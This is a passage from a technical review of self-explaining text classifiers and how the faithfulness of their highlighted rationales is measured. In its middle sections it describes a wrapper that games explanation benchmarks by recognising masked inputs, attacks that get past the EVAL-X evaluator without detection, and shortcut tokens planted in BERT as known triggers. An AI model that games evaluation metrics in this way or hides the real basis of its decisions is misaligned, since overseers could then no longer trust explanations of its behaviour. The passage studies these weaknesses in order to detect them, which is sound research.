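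Chan and colleagues also weakened integrated gradients in this comparison by running it with only three steps. With fifty steps, the learned extractor's lead in comprehensiveness on SST shrinks from 0.200 to 0.054, which is less than the extractor's spread of 0.090 between runs. The extractor still leads in plausibility, 85.8 to 57.7, and is about 110 times faster than fifty-step integrated gradients because it needs only one pass through the network.

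### Which design choices matter?

Chan and colleagues varied the design of the shared-encoder version on SST. Its extractor normally scores each word's vector with a single linear layer. Replacing that layer with a bigger network made the highlights match people's more closely but also made them less sufficient.

| Output layer of the extractor | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | AUPRC | Accuracy |
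|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 0.302 | 0.113 | 82.6 | 93.7 |
| two hidden layers of 2,048 units | 0.323 | 0.144 | 83.8 | 93.7 |
| three hidden layers of 4,096 units | 0.295 | 0.154 | 84.5 | 93.2 |

Chan and colleagues conclude that a smaller output layer favours faithfulness and a larger one favours plausibility. The effect is modest, and comprehensiveness shows no trend. One possible reason is that a linear layer has to rely more on what the shared encoder already represents for the classifier, while a large layer can itself learn to predict what annotators would mark.

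Neither faithfulness loss works well alone. With only the comprehensiveness loss, comprehensiveness rose to 0.350, but sufficiency was a poor 0.310. With only the sufficiency loss, comprehensiveness fell to 0.166, and sufficiency was 0.152, worse than the 0.113 from both losses together. But higher scores after this training don't necessarily mean better explanations, since even randomly chosen words reached a comprehensiveness of 0.171 when the model was trained to depend on them.

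### How many human highlights does it take?

Jointly trained extractors need surprisingly few highlighted examples, at least for some tasks. When only 0.5 percent of the SST training snippets (35 snippets) had highlights, both the separate-encoder and the shared-encoder versions still reached an AUPRC of about 75. With every snippet highlighted, they reached 85.8 and 82.6 respectively, compared with 44.9 for random scores. Chan and colleagues found a similar result on CoS-E, where 0.5 percent is 44 questions.

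SST is an easy case, because its rule-based gold rationales consist of strongly worded phrases, and pretraining already gives a language model much of the information needed to identify strong words. Chan and colleagues also tracked only AUPRC in this experiment, so it is unclear whether faithfulness and accuracy hold up as well with so few highlights. Human highlights did not help UNIREX with integrated gradients, whose AUPRC stayed below that of the untrained formula at every amount of supervision.

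Ghasemi Madani and Minervini got a less encouraging result with REFER. Plausibility barely changed as the share of training texts with highlights rose from 0.1 to 10 percent. Matching full supervision took 50 percent, which is a lot for what they describe as effective training with minimal supervision. More highlights also lowered task performance.

### What people made of the highlights

Chan and colleagues also had five annotators read 50 SST snippets with highlighted words, guess whether the model had predicted "positive" or "negative", and rate their confidence in the guess from 1 to 4. In a second task, the annotators saw the model's prediction and rated from 1 to 5 how well the highlights fitted it. Every method highlighted as many words as the gold rationale did.

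| Highlights | Correct guesses (%) | Confidence (1–4) | Fit with the prediction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.0 | 3.02 | – |
| gold rationale | 81.2 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| UNIREX, learned extractor | 83.6 | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| saliency guided training with human highlights | 80.8 | 2.34 | 3.64 |
| UNIREX, integrated gradients with human highlights | 72.0 | 2.00 | 3.26 |
| A2R+P | 41.2 | 2.83 | 2.97 |

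The ratings in the last column are the best evidence that the learned highlights are plausible, because people thought they fitted the prediction almost exactly as well as the gold rationales. The guesses are harder to interpret because the learned extractor's lead over gold is 2.4 points, or six of 250 guesses, and the annotators agreed poorly with one another. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several people in which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.25 for the guesses, 0.13 for confidence and 0.16 for fit.

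People also guessed best with no highlights. For both the gold rationale and the plain text, the right answer was the snippet's correct label, so the highlighting seems to have lowered accuracy by almost eleven points. Chan and colleagues suggest that gold fell short because a model's prediction can differ from the correct label, but that can't be the reason here, since guesses were scored against the correct label. Perhaps people paid too much attention to the highlighted words. A person who ignored the highlights and judged the snippet would have matched the prediction of the learned extractor's model about 87 percent of the time, assuming the person's mistakes and the model's were unrelated. So the learned highlights were convincing but didn't help people predict the model's output.

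A2R+P highlighted plausible words that failed to explain its predictions. Its AUPRC on SST was 85.6, practically the same as the learned extractor's, yet people guessed its prediction only 41.2 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The words pointed to the correct label, but the model had often predicted the other one. For the snippet "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", A2R+P predicted "positive", and all five annotators gave its highlight the lowest rating for fit. It predicted "positive" in all six of the examples that Chan and colleagues print. The 41.2 percent is also far too low for a model with a reported accuracy of 81.3 percent, so the run that people saw may have predicted the same label every time.

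### REFER trades one kind of faithfulness for another

REFER's extractor also learns from the faithfulness losses. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini tested REFER on CoS-E and e-SNLI and took the UNIREX scores from Chan and colleagues. The table compares REFER, trained with all its losses, with the better of the two UNIREX versions on each dataset.

| Dataset | Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | AUPRC | Task score | Composite |
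|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | UNIREX, separate encoders | 0.293 | 0.321 | 76.4 | 62.5 | 0.813 |
| CoS-E | REFER | 0.121 | 0.149 | 73.9 | 64.2 | 0.808 |
| e-SNLI | UNIREX, shared encoder | 0.353 | 0.356 | 87.6 | 90.6 | 0.838 |
| e-SNLI | REFER | 0.309 | 0.040 | 87.1 | 91.1 | 0.957 |

REFER's e-SNLI result is the strongest of any method that trains on human highlights. REFER keeps plausibility and task performance, and its highlighted words are nearly enough on their own to preserve the prediction. But its comprehensiveness is lower than UNIREX's on both datasets, and on CoS-E it is less than half of UNIREX's. In the paper's abstract, REFER has a 3 percent advantage on CoS-E, but in the full results it is slightly behind.

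A cleaner comparison uses REFER alone, with and without its explanation losses. On e-SNLI, adding them raised comprehensiveness from 0.243 to 0.329, improved sufficiency from 0.205 to 0.059 and raised token F1 from 0.25 to 0.79. Macro F1 went from 90.5 to 90.4. On this dataset, at least, faithfulness and plausibility scores both improved with essentially no drop in task performance.

On CoS-E, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini tried nine combinations of weights for the faithfulness and plausibility losses. Plausibility tended to fall slightly as faithfulness rose, and they could not raise both past a certain level. Task performance stayed fairly stable throughout.

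Without the plausibility loss, REFER had a perfect sufficiency score of 0.000 on both datasets, but its token F1 was only 0.38 on CoS-E and 0.44 on e-SNLI. The extractor may have found words that really are sufficient but that annotators overlooked, or it may have learned to encode the label, which would give the same pattern.

### RTP, without training on human highlights

Brinner and Zarrieß tested RTP, their rationalized transformer predictor, on Movies and on INAS, a set of 954 titles and abstracts from invasion biology. On INAS, the model must decide which of ten hypotheses about invasive species a paper addresses, and some papers address several. The table includes two methods that explain an ordinary classifier after it is trained and a model that learned from human highlights. AUPRC is on a scale from 0 to 1 here.

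| Dataset | Method | Task F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | Shapley sampling | 0.965 | 0.442 | 0.827 | −0.029 |
| Movies | network that imitates MaRC | 0.965 | 0.565 | 0.652 | −0.016 |
| Movies | trained on human highlights | 0.980 | 0.670 | 0.638 | 0.001 |
| Movies | RTP | 0.975 | 0.567 | 0.851 | −0.029 |
| INAS | Shapley sampling | 0.776 | 0.309 | 0.587 | −0.012 |
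| INAS | network that imitates MaRC | 0.776 | 0.431 | 0.503 | 0.044 |
| INAS | trained on human highlights | 0.730 | 0.557 | 0.396 | 0.005 |
| INAS | RTP | 0.777 | 0.445 | 0.697 | 0.088 |

RTP is as accurate as an ordinary classifier. Its one-point lead on Movies amounts to two reviews, and Brinner and Zarrieß attribute it to variation between training runs. On Movies, RTP also matches or beats Shapley sampling on both faithfulness scores, and it needs one pass through the network instead of hundreds.

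RTP's plausibility is well above chance, which is 0.316 on Movies and 0.220 on INAS. It is about 0.1 below that of the model trained on human highlights, but that model's comprehensiveness is 0.2 to 0.3 below RTP's. This is a milder form of the trade-off seen on MultiRC, with different methods and data. A network that imitates MaRC but is not jointly trained matches human highlights about as well as RTP does, so joint training seems to help mainly with faithfulness.

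RTP does poorly on sufficiency on INAS, where its score of 0.088 is worse than those of integrated gradients, occlusion and MaRC. Brinner and Zarrieß explain that picking a few informative words scattered across the text is a good way to get a low sufficiency score, and that RTP's training discourages this because it favours whole phrases. Phrases are easier to read and closer to what annotators mark, so this is another small loss in exchange for plausibility.

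These results don't show whether RTP is more faithful than UNIREX, because Brinner and Zarrieß did not include UNIREX or REFER in their comparison. They average faithfulness over 19 rationale lengths, from 5 to 95 percent, and use the probability of the correct label instead of the predicted one. They also use the fuller set of human highlights for Movies.

### Is human highlighting worth the money?

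Two studies from 2025 suggest that human annotation, which is expensive, helps less than the best UNIREX results imply. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained one of BERT's 144 attention heads to match human highlights. Each head has its own set of attention weights, which control how much each token's vector takes from the other tokens. They penalised the squared difference between the chosen head's attention to each word and the annotators' marks, then used that attention as the rationale. The table compares the result on HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 English posts, with published scores for plain BERT attention.

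| Score | Plain BERT attention | Trained attention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| Token F1 | 0.497 | 0.651 |
| AUPRC | 0.778 | 0.753 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency | 0.057 | −0.013 |

Accuracy held steady and the highlights matched human ones better by token F1, but AUPRC and comprehensiveness fell slightly. Only the sufficiency score supports Eilertsen and colleagues' claim that the explanations are more faithful. On Portuguese comments, the trained attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.454, about half of what LIME and SHAP reached on a similar model without this training (0.909 and 0.846). The training does little to make the model use the highlighted words, because 143 other attention heads can still attend to anything else.

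The size of the gain in token F1 is also unclear. In their own test without attention training, the chosen head had a token F1 of 0.122, far below the published 0.497, so the improvement is either 0.53 or 0.15 depending on the baseline. Although accuracy held steady, the model became worse at telling toxic from harmless posts when both mention an identity group, with the area under the ROC curve falling from 0.762 to 0.714. It did get better at catching toxic posts about such groups.

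Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, tested whether human highlights make a classifier more accurate. The classifier had to identify which of 69 primary cancer sites matched a pathology report. Cancer data specialists had highlighted the evidence in tens of thousands of reports, usually about 14 words out of nearly 600. Supervising the model word by word worked worst in early trials, so Metzner and colleagues added each highlight to the training data as a separate short text with the report's label.

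| Training data | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.885 | 0.567 |
| the same reports and 96,679 highlights | 0.888 | 0.571 |
| the same reports and 96,679 more reports | 0.903 | 0.611 |

The highlights barely improved performance, and the same number of extra labelled reports helped more. A second model, with an added attention mechanism for phrases, gained more from the highlights but still did best with extra reports. When Metzner and colleagues added highlights for only a few common cancers, overall performance usually dropped. They recommend labelling more documents if accuracy is the goal.

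Highlights brought the second model's attention only slightly closer to what the specialists had marked, and extra reports helped nearly as much. Metzner and colleagues also trained the first model on reports with the highlighted words removed. Its accuracy on full reports was 0.881, compared with 0.885 after normal training. A pathology report evidently contains much more evidence than a specialist marks. The same redundancy makes human highlights score badly on comprehensiveness in long film reviews.

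Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*, replaced most of the human highlights with ones from an entailment model, which judges whether one sentence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another. They fine-tuned this model on 10 percent of the human rationales, then used it to compare every sentence in a document with the claim to be checked. The sentences that supported or contradicted the claim became the training targets for an extractor. The method only suits tasks with true-or-false answers. The table gives sentence F1, which is like token F1 but counts whole sentences.

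| Dataset | All human rationales | Entailment model with 10% of them | Information bottleneck, no human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 83.4 | 80.1 | 38.9 |
| MultiRC | 64.1 | 56.4 | 23.1 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 76.0 | 29.6 | 10.3 |

The substitute is nearly as good as full annotation on FEVER but fails on BoolQ, where annotators often marked several consecutive sentences. Many of these sentences have no obvious connection to the question when read alone, so the entailment model rejects them, and the extractor selects only a fifth as many sentences as the annotators did.

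Yeo and colleagues built this extractor into a select-predict pipeline that reached 93.7 percent accuracy on FEVER, compared with 93.0 for a model that read the full text. On MultiRC, the pipeline scored 3.5 points below the full-text model. They did not measure faithfulness because they assumed that a predictor which sees only the selected sentences must be faithful to them. Label encoding shows that this assumption can fail, although an extractor trained on targets from an entailment model has less opportunity to learn such a code than one trained only on the predictor's success.

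## Are the faithfulness gains real when the metric was the training target?

UNIREX trains its task model on texts with words missing, and researchers then score its explanations on the same kind of text. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores could therefore improve even if the highlights don't become a better guide to how the model handles ordinary text. Some of the improvement seems to be of this kind, but the published experiments don't show how much.

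### What deleting words does to a model

A classifier normally trains on whole sentences. When a researcher deletes "superb" from the review used earlier, the model sees "the plot is dull but the acting is", a fragment unlike its training data. Its confidence may fall because it has lost important evidence or because it reacts unpredictably to broken sentences. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in earlier work on image classifiers.

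In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think the objection needs a stronger argument. They point out that, for any one trained model, the researcher removed the words and the output changed, so the cause of the fall is clear. Asking how the model would have reacted if broken sentences were familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

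They argue that a model's reaction to masked text depends on things it never learned from data, such as its random starting weights and its designer's settings. They give the example of a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. To test a word's importance, the researcher replaces it with BERT's mask token, so the model's output for every word is compared with the same number, its output for a lone mask token. The training data contained no mask tokens, so that number is largely an accident. Suppose two training runs both give "superb" a probability of 0.95, but one gives the mask token 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9. Comprehensiveness is then 0.45 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about "superb".

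The method of masking matters too. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from each text in five ways and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced words with the mask token or blocked the model's attention to them. Replacing the words' vectors with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy on film-review snippets by up to 10 points more. Averaging predictions over plausible substitute words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it produces the most natural text.

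### High scores for random highlights

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how far a model can exploit its handling of masked text. They put a wrapper around an ordinary classifier. The wrapper contains a second BERT model, the case detector, which learns to recognise whether an input is a whole text, a highlight on its own, or a text with its highlight removed. For the last two it also guesses which label the classifier predicted on the whole text. The wrapper then responds as follows:

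| Detected input | Output |
|---|---|
| whole text | the classifier's normal prediction |
| highlight only, predicted label y | probability 1 for y |
| highlight removed, predicted label y | probability 0 for y |

If the detector never makes a mistake, both scores reach their best possible values. For a review that the classifier labels positive with probability 0.9, comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The table gives the results on Movies, where each highlight covered 10 percent of the text. Hsia and colleagues report sufficiency with the sign reversed, but the table uses the original sign, so lower is better.

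| Highlights | Comprehensiveness | With wrapper | Sufficiency | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4, and the wrapper did not change the highlights on whole texts. Random words with the wrapper scored far better than LIME without it. Sufficiency changed little because the classifier was already about 86 percent confident with the highlight alone.

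The results for random words on Movies and BoolQ are identical to two decimal places, so one set may be a copying error. The conclusion doesn't depend on either set, since the wrapper also raised the comprehensiveness of random words from 0.10 to 0.75 on MultiRC and from 0.04 to 0.91 on FEVER. F1 fell by up to 1.5 points on those two datasets, presumably because the detector sometimes misclassified a whole text as a fragment.

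UNIREX's two faithfulness losses reward the same behaviour as this wrapper. They fall when the model is confident on the highlight alone and unsure without it, regardless of how it handles whole texts. A language model can easily distinguish a fragment from a complete review, so ordinary training could make it behave somewhat like the wrapper without anyone intending it. The margins in UNIREX's losses limit this effect.

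Hsia and colleagues also attacked EVAL-X, the separate predictor that Jethani and colleagues trained on random subsets of the input to expose label encoding. Their first attack takes the classifier's predicted label and picks the words in the text that are most typical of that label in the training data, using the ratio

frequency of the word in texts with this label / frequency in texts with other labels

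The selection uses nothing else about the classifier. With ten words from each film review, EVAL-X recovered the correct label 83.7 percent of the time, compared with 92.5 percent for the classifier on full reviews. Hsia and colleagues consider an attack detected if accuracy drops by more than 10 percent, so this one went undetected. With a hundred words, EVAL-X reached 92.4 percent.

The second attack searches each text for a single word that makes EVAL-X give the desired answer. An attacker who can't query EVAL-X can train several imitations of it and choose words by majority vote, although this reliably avoided detection only with highlights of 50 words or more.

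The first attack is less damaging than it sounds, because words typical of positive reviews are real evidence that a review is positive, and EVAL-X should score them as informative. EVAL-X was meant to catch codes made of full stops, which this attack doesn't use. But the result shows that EVAL-X measures whether the words are evidence for the label, not whether the classifier used them. For example, a model that relied entirely on Pellow's byline would pass if it highlighted "drags" and "fall flat".

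### Random words after faithfulness training

On SST, Chan and colleagues replaced the extractor with highlights made of random words or of the words annotators had left unmarked. These highlights still had respectable comprehensiveness after faithfulness training. The table compares them with other sources of highlights, each with its own task model.

| Highlights | Faithfulness losses? | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
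|---|---|---|---|---|
| integrated gradients, 3 steps | no | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.8 |
| random words | yes | 0.171 | 0.327 | 94.1 |
| words outside the gold rationale | yes | 0.242 | 0.357 | 93.5 |
| gold rationale | yes | 0.232 | 0.249 | 93.8 |
| integrated gradients, 3 steps | yes | 0.292 | 0.171 | 93.0 |
| learned extractor, separate encoder | yes | 0.319 | 0.167 | 93.8 |

After faithfulness training, randomly highlighted words had higher comprehensiveness than words chosen by integrated gradients had on a plain model. The random highlights had no pattern to learn, so the model can't have learned to depend on particular words. If training did raise the score, it must have done so by making the model less confident whenever words are missing.

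Training may not have raised it, however. Chan and colleagues don't report how random words score on the plain model, and deleting random words from a 19-word snippet will sometimes remove the decisive one. The plain model's 0.119 is also an unfairly low baseline, because it comes from three-step integrated gradients. The words outside the gold rationale are stronger evidence, since they scored slightly above the gold rationale and the results varied little between runs. A model that relied on strongly worded phrases in the usual way should have been affected much more by losing those phrases than by losing the rest.

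Sufficiency separates the rows much better. Random words and unmarked words both scored worse than the plain baseline, while the learned extractor scored clearly better. Training apparently can't make a model confident from words that carry almost no information about the film. The learned extractor's advantage is therefore at least partly real, because its highlights preserve the prediction far better than random ones do.

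Chan and colleagues could have settled more by deleting random words from the model trained with the learned extractor. An invented example shows why. Suppose that after faithfulness training, the byline model gives Pellow's review these probabilities of "negative":

| Input | Probability, case A | Probability, case B |
|---|---|---|
| full review | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "drags" and "fall flat" removed | 0.40 | 0.40 |
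| three random words removed | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.55 in both cases. In case A, the model has learned to lose confidence whenever words are missing, and it may still rely on the byline as much as before. In case B, the model reacts specifically to the criticism, so the reader learns something true about the model from the highlight. The learned extractor's score of 0.319 fits either case or a mixture of the two.

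### Does training on masked texts make the test valid?

A defender of joint training can reply that the masked-input problem arises only because masked texts differ from the model's training data. If the model trains on masked texts, its predictions on them reflect what it has learned, and the scores become meaningful. Hase and colleagues recommend this training, and some 2026 work on interpretable language models requires it.

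In their version, each training text appears twice, once whole and once with most of its words removed at random, with the correct label both times. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It made models much better at classifying texts with random words missing, by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between masking methods almost disappeared.

Training on masked texts also made most explanations score worse. Hase and colleagues tried random search, which draws many random highlights for a text and keeps whichever scores best. On yes/no questions from BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of these highlights fell from 0.558 on ordinary models to 0.316 on models trained with masked texts. On sentence pairs from SNLI, sufficiency worsened from −0.015 to 0.154. They explain that when masked text is unfamiliar to a model, it is easier to find some set of words that happens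 to push the model's confidence to 0 or 1.

The training also changed some rankings. On ordinary SNLI models, Anchors, which looks for a few words that almost always preserve the prediction, had better sufficiency than LIME (0.119 vs. 0.200, where lower is better). After training with masked texts, LIME had the better score (0.271 vs. 0.310 for Anchors).

The defence is weaker for UNIREX because of how it trains the model. Hase and colleagues mask words at random and always train the model to give the correct label, so their training doesn't favour any extractor. UNIREX masks the words its own extractor picked and trains the model to do badly without them. This makes masked texts familiar to the model, but it also teaches the model the reaction that the test measures.

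Researchers found a related fault in RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), Hooker and colleagues' method for addressing unfamiliar inputs. ROAR deletes the words or pixels that an explanation marks as important, retrains the model on what is left and measures how much accuracy falls. The fault is another form of label encoding, because the pattern of gaps can itself reveal the label. The retrained model may therefore stay accurate even when the deletions removed all the real evidence.

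Hsia and colleagues object more generally that a retrained model is no longer the one people wanted to explain. This is a problem for a bank that has to account for last year's loan decisions, because it can't do so with a model it trained this year. Developers who train with masked texts from the start avoid the problem if they deploy the same model they tested. UNIREX is meant for such developers, so the stronger objection to its scores is that its training taught the model how to respond to the test.

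### Gentler deletion

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, propose a compromise. They fine-tune a copy of the classifier on texts with a limited share of words removed at random, without using any explanation. To test a highlight, they then remove only a random part of it, so that the text never has more gaps than the copy trained on:

words removed = the smaller of α × (length of highlight) and β × (length of text)

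With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, a 40-word highlight in a 100-word text would lose ten words instead of twenty. Repeating the removal with different random choices gives an average fall in accuracy. The same fine-tuned copy is used for every extractor, and because it was trained on random masks, the gaps in those masks can't reveal the label.

To test whether F-Fidelity works better than ordinary deletion, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to highlights from a good attribution method. A sound score should rank the six versions from least to most noisy. For one image attribution method, the ordinary deletion score ranked them in nearly the reverse order, with a rank correlation of 0.81, while F-Fidelity had a correlation of −0.60. A perfect ranking would give −1.

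On text, however, the ordinary score ranked the versions almost perfectly for both film-review snippets and BoolQ, and the extra steps did not improve the ranking. Zheng and colleagues conclude that text classifiers often tolerate missing words well, and they recommend the simpler scores for many text tasks. This is the best evidence that the masked-input problem is less serious for text than critics suggest.

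But the test was easy, because each version differed from the next by a fifth of the noise range. It also compared highlights on a single, normally trained classifier, so it doesn't show that the scores can be trusted when a model has been trained to improve them, or when each method has its own model.

### Scores from different models

In *UNIREX*, Chan and colleagues mostly compare scores from different task models, such as 0.319 for the learned extractor and 0.119 for integrated gradients. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows with simple artificial models that a model's inner workings limit how high or low its scores can be, regardless of the quality of the highlights.

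Suppose two models both give "superb cast, superb script" a probability of 0.9 for "positive". The first needs only one "superb", while the second needs both and falls to 0.1 if either is missing. With one "superb" highlighted, comprehensiveness is 0 for the first model and 0.8 for the second. Highlighting the other "superb" would give the same scores, so they reflect a difference between the models and can't be used to tell which highlight is better.

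The proposed remedy is to rescale each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model. This makes scores comparable across models but takes a lot of computation. It would be especially useful for UNIREX, because faithfulness training may raise both limits. If random words score 0.171 after such training, a raw score of 0.319 is less impressive than it would be on a model where random words score zero.

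### Comparing highlights with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, use a cheaper remedy that needs no retraining. They compare every highlight with 50 random sets of words of the same size, on the same model and the same text. They first measure how much of the prediction the highlight preserves:

retention = (score with only the highlight − score with empty text) / (score with full text − score with empty text)

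For "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", a model's score for "positive" is 0.78 on the full text, 0.72 on only the highlighted words "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 with no text. The highlight's retention is therefore (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. If 46 of 50 random sets of words retain less, the highlight's win rate is 92 percent. A highlight no better than chance would have a win rate of about 50 percent.

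Basu and Chakraborty mask the other words both by deleting them and by replacing them with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding words typical of one label. In the same example, replacement lowers retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68 percent.

They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets, and highlighted the 20 percent of words with the highest attention or gradient scores. With deletion, the highlighted words had a win rate below 50 percent against random words in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In film-review snippets, the gradient method sometimes picked the opening "a" and missed every adjective. A raw sufficiency score would not have shown that random words did better.

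The count of 18 overstates how often highlights are worse than random. Half of these win rates were between 45 and 50 percent, and Basu and Chakraborty report confidence intervals of up to 5.5 points either way. Roughly nine combinations were therefore about as good as random, which is still a poor result for an explanation.

The masking method could reverse a verdict, as these win rates for attention highlights show.

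| Model and dataset | Deletion (%) | Replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB film reviews | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek, film-review snippets | 62.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3 | 77.5 |

The first row is an exception. On short texts the typical gap was under two points, and only five of the 28 attention results crossed Basu and Chakraborty's 55 percent minimum for positive evidence. But the one large gap would have changed a developer's choice of method. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention scored slightly higher than gradients under deletion but about 40 points lower under replacement.

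Neither method is clearly correct. Basu and Chakraborty say replacement keeps the input closer to normal text, but their example turns the sentence into "gorgeous a seductive an", which is no more natural than "gorgeous seductive". Replacement words can also introduce misleading evidence. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both win rates and treating a disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, which seems sensible.

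They counted how many individual highlights were significantly better than random on BERT, the kind of model that most rationale research uses. They found none for integrated gradients on any of five datasets. For LIME, they found 11.4 percent on film-review snippets and none elsewhere. A count of zero is still compatible with a few dozen clear successes, because with 100 random sets per text the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and the correction for testing 500 texts at once then allows either no significant results or at least fifty.

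ICE also tests whether faithfulness and plausibility are related. On e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty compared each highlight's win rate with its overlap with the words people had marked. The correlation was between −0.02 and 0.04 for three models and both attribution methods. The test used one dataset, and samples of about 400 texts can't rule out a weak correlation, but the result doesn't support treating agreement with people as a sign of faithfulness.

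No one has yet applied the method to a jointly trained extractor, where it would provide the missing control. It would expose the wrapper of Hsia and colleagues when the highlights are random, since random words can't consistently score higher than other random words. It might not expose the wrapper around LIME, because the case detector has learned to recognise LIME's highlights specifically and could respond to them more strongly than to random sets.

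Another reason for caution is that no single faithfulness metric works across all tasks, a finding Basu and Chakraborty cite from Zaman and Srivastava's *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025). Sun takes a similar view in a doctoral thesis on explaining language models.

### Planting a known answer

All of these repairs still infer what a model relied on from its behaviour on damaged text. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoid this by building a model whose reasons they already know. They invent two tokens that occur nowhere in the data, insert them into copies of real texts, and label each copy according to its token. They then add the copies to the training set, making it 20 percent larger. A model trained on this mixture learns to use the tokens when they are present and to read the text normally otherwise.

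Tests on new texts that all contain the shortcut confirm that the model uses it. As expected, the BERT models trained with the shortcut were right at least 99.7 percent of the time, while those trained on the original data were right 50 percent of the time. The shortcut models also lost no more than 0.6 points of accuracy on ordinary texts. Because these models use the shortcut, a faithful highlight must rank the planted tokens first on texts that contain it.

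In one kind of shortcut, the label token counted only if another special token was also present, and in another kind, the order of two tokens decided the label. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT, as a range across three datasets and three kinds of shortcut.

| Method | Share found |
|---|---|
| gradient, by length of each token's gradient vector | 0.87 to 1.00 |
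| gradient, by average of the vector's numbers | 0.34 to 0.46 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.59 to 1.00 |
| integrated gradients, best baseline | 0.47 to 0.99 |
| input times gradient | 0.29 to 0.59 |

The simplest method, which uses gradients, performed best, but only in one form. Averaging the numbers in a token's gradient ruined the result because positive and negative values cancel. Increasing integrated gradients from 100 to 1,000 steps barely helped, while the choice of baseline mattered a great deal. The ranking was also specific to BERT. On an older recurrent network, the best gradient method from the BERT tests found only about half of the planted tokens in most of the two-token tests.

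These results cast some doubt on the baselines in *UNIREX*. Chan and colleagues score each token by summing its gradient values, which ranks tokens in the same order as averaging them. Their plain gradient baseline was therefore probably much weaker than necessary, and the learned extractor might have had a smaller lead over a better gradient baseline.

A planted token is easier to find than most of what a model relies on, because it is a single unusual word that fully determines the label, whereas real models combine many weak clues. Bastings and colleagues also tested only attribution methods, so their results are not direct evidence about learned extractors.

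The same procedure would work well for a jointly trained extractor because it could distinguish the two ways training can raise the scores. A developer would plant a token such as Pellow's byline, train UNIREX with human highlights that never include it, and then test the task model on whole texts where the token contradicts the criticism. If the model's predictions follow the criticism, training has removed the shortcut and made the highlight faithful. If they still follow the token while the extractor marks "drags" and "fall flat", the explanation is false, no matter how high its comprehensiveness score is.

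## Do these explanations hold up on unseen datasets and tasks?

A sentiment model trained on film reviews may later be used on restaurant reviews, next year's slang or posts from an extremist forum. Its accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility may each drop on the new data. In published tests, faithfulness scores usually hold up better than accuracy, although some of those scores are misleading. Researchers have tested plausibility far less, and in one small test it dropped sharply.

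### UNIREX outside film reviews

Chan and colleagues trained UNIREX on SST, then ran the task model and extractor on five other datasets without further training (zero-shot transfer). Yelp (restaurant reviews) and Amazon (product reviews) pose the same task as SST. The other three pose new tasks: detecting hate speech in posts from Stormfront (a white supremacist forum), offensive speech (OffenseEval), and irony in tweets (SemEval 2018).

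The table gives comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, so higher is better. A positive number means that removing the highlighted words lowers the model's confidence more than removing all the other words.

| Dataset | Integrated gradients, plain model | UNIREX, integrated gradients | UNIREX, separate encoders | UNIREX, shared encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | −0.138 | 0.120 | 0.151 | 0.189 |
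| Yelp | −0.149 | 0.013 | 0.169 | 0.114 |
| Amazon | −0.148 | 0.057 | 0.133 | 0.097 |
| Stormfront | −0.109 | 0.127 | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| OffenseEval | −0.146 | −0.029 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| SemEval 2018 | −0.120 | −0.028 | 0.047 | 0.027 |

The separate-encoder version scores as well on Yelp and Amazon as on SST, within the variation between runs, but drops to about 0.05 on the new tasks. It has the best score on four of the six datasets. The shared-encoder version scores best on SST, and UNIREX with integrated gradients scores best on Stormfront by a wide margin. Both learned extractors score above zero on all six datasets, although Chan and colleagues credit only the separate-encoder version with this.

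Integrated gradients on a plain model score below zero on every dataset here, but Chan and colleagues again used only three steps. On SST, ten steps raise the score from −0.138 to 0.011, and fifty raise it to 0.066. If integrated gradients used more steps, the learned extractors would probably still lead on Yelp and Amazon, but their lead on the new tasks could disappear.

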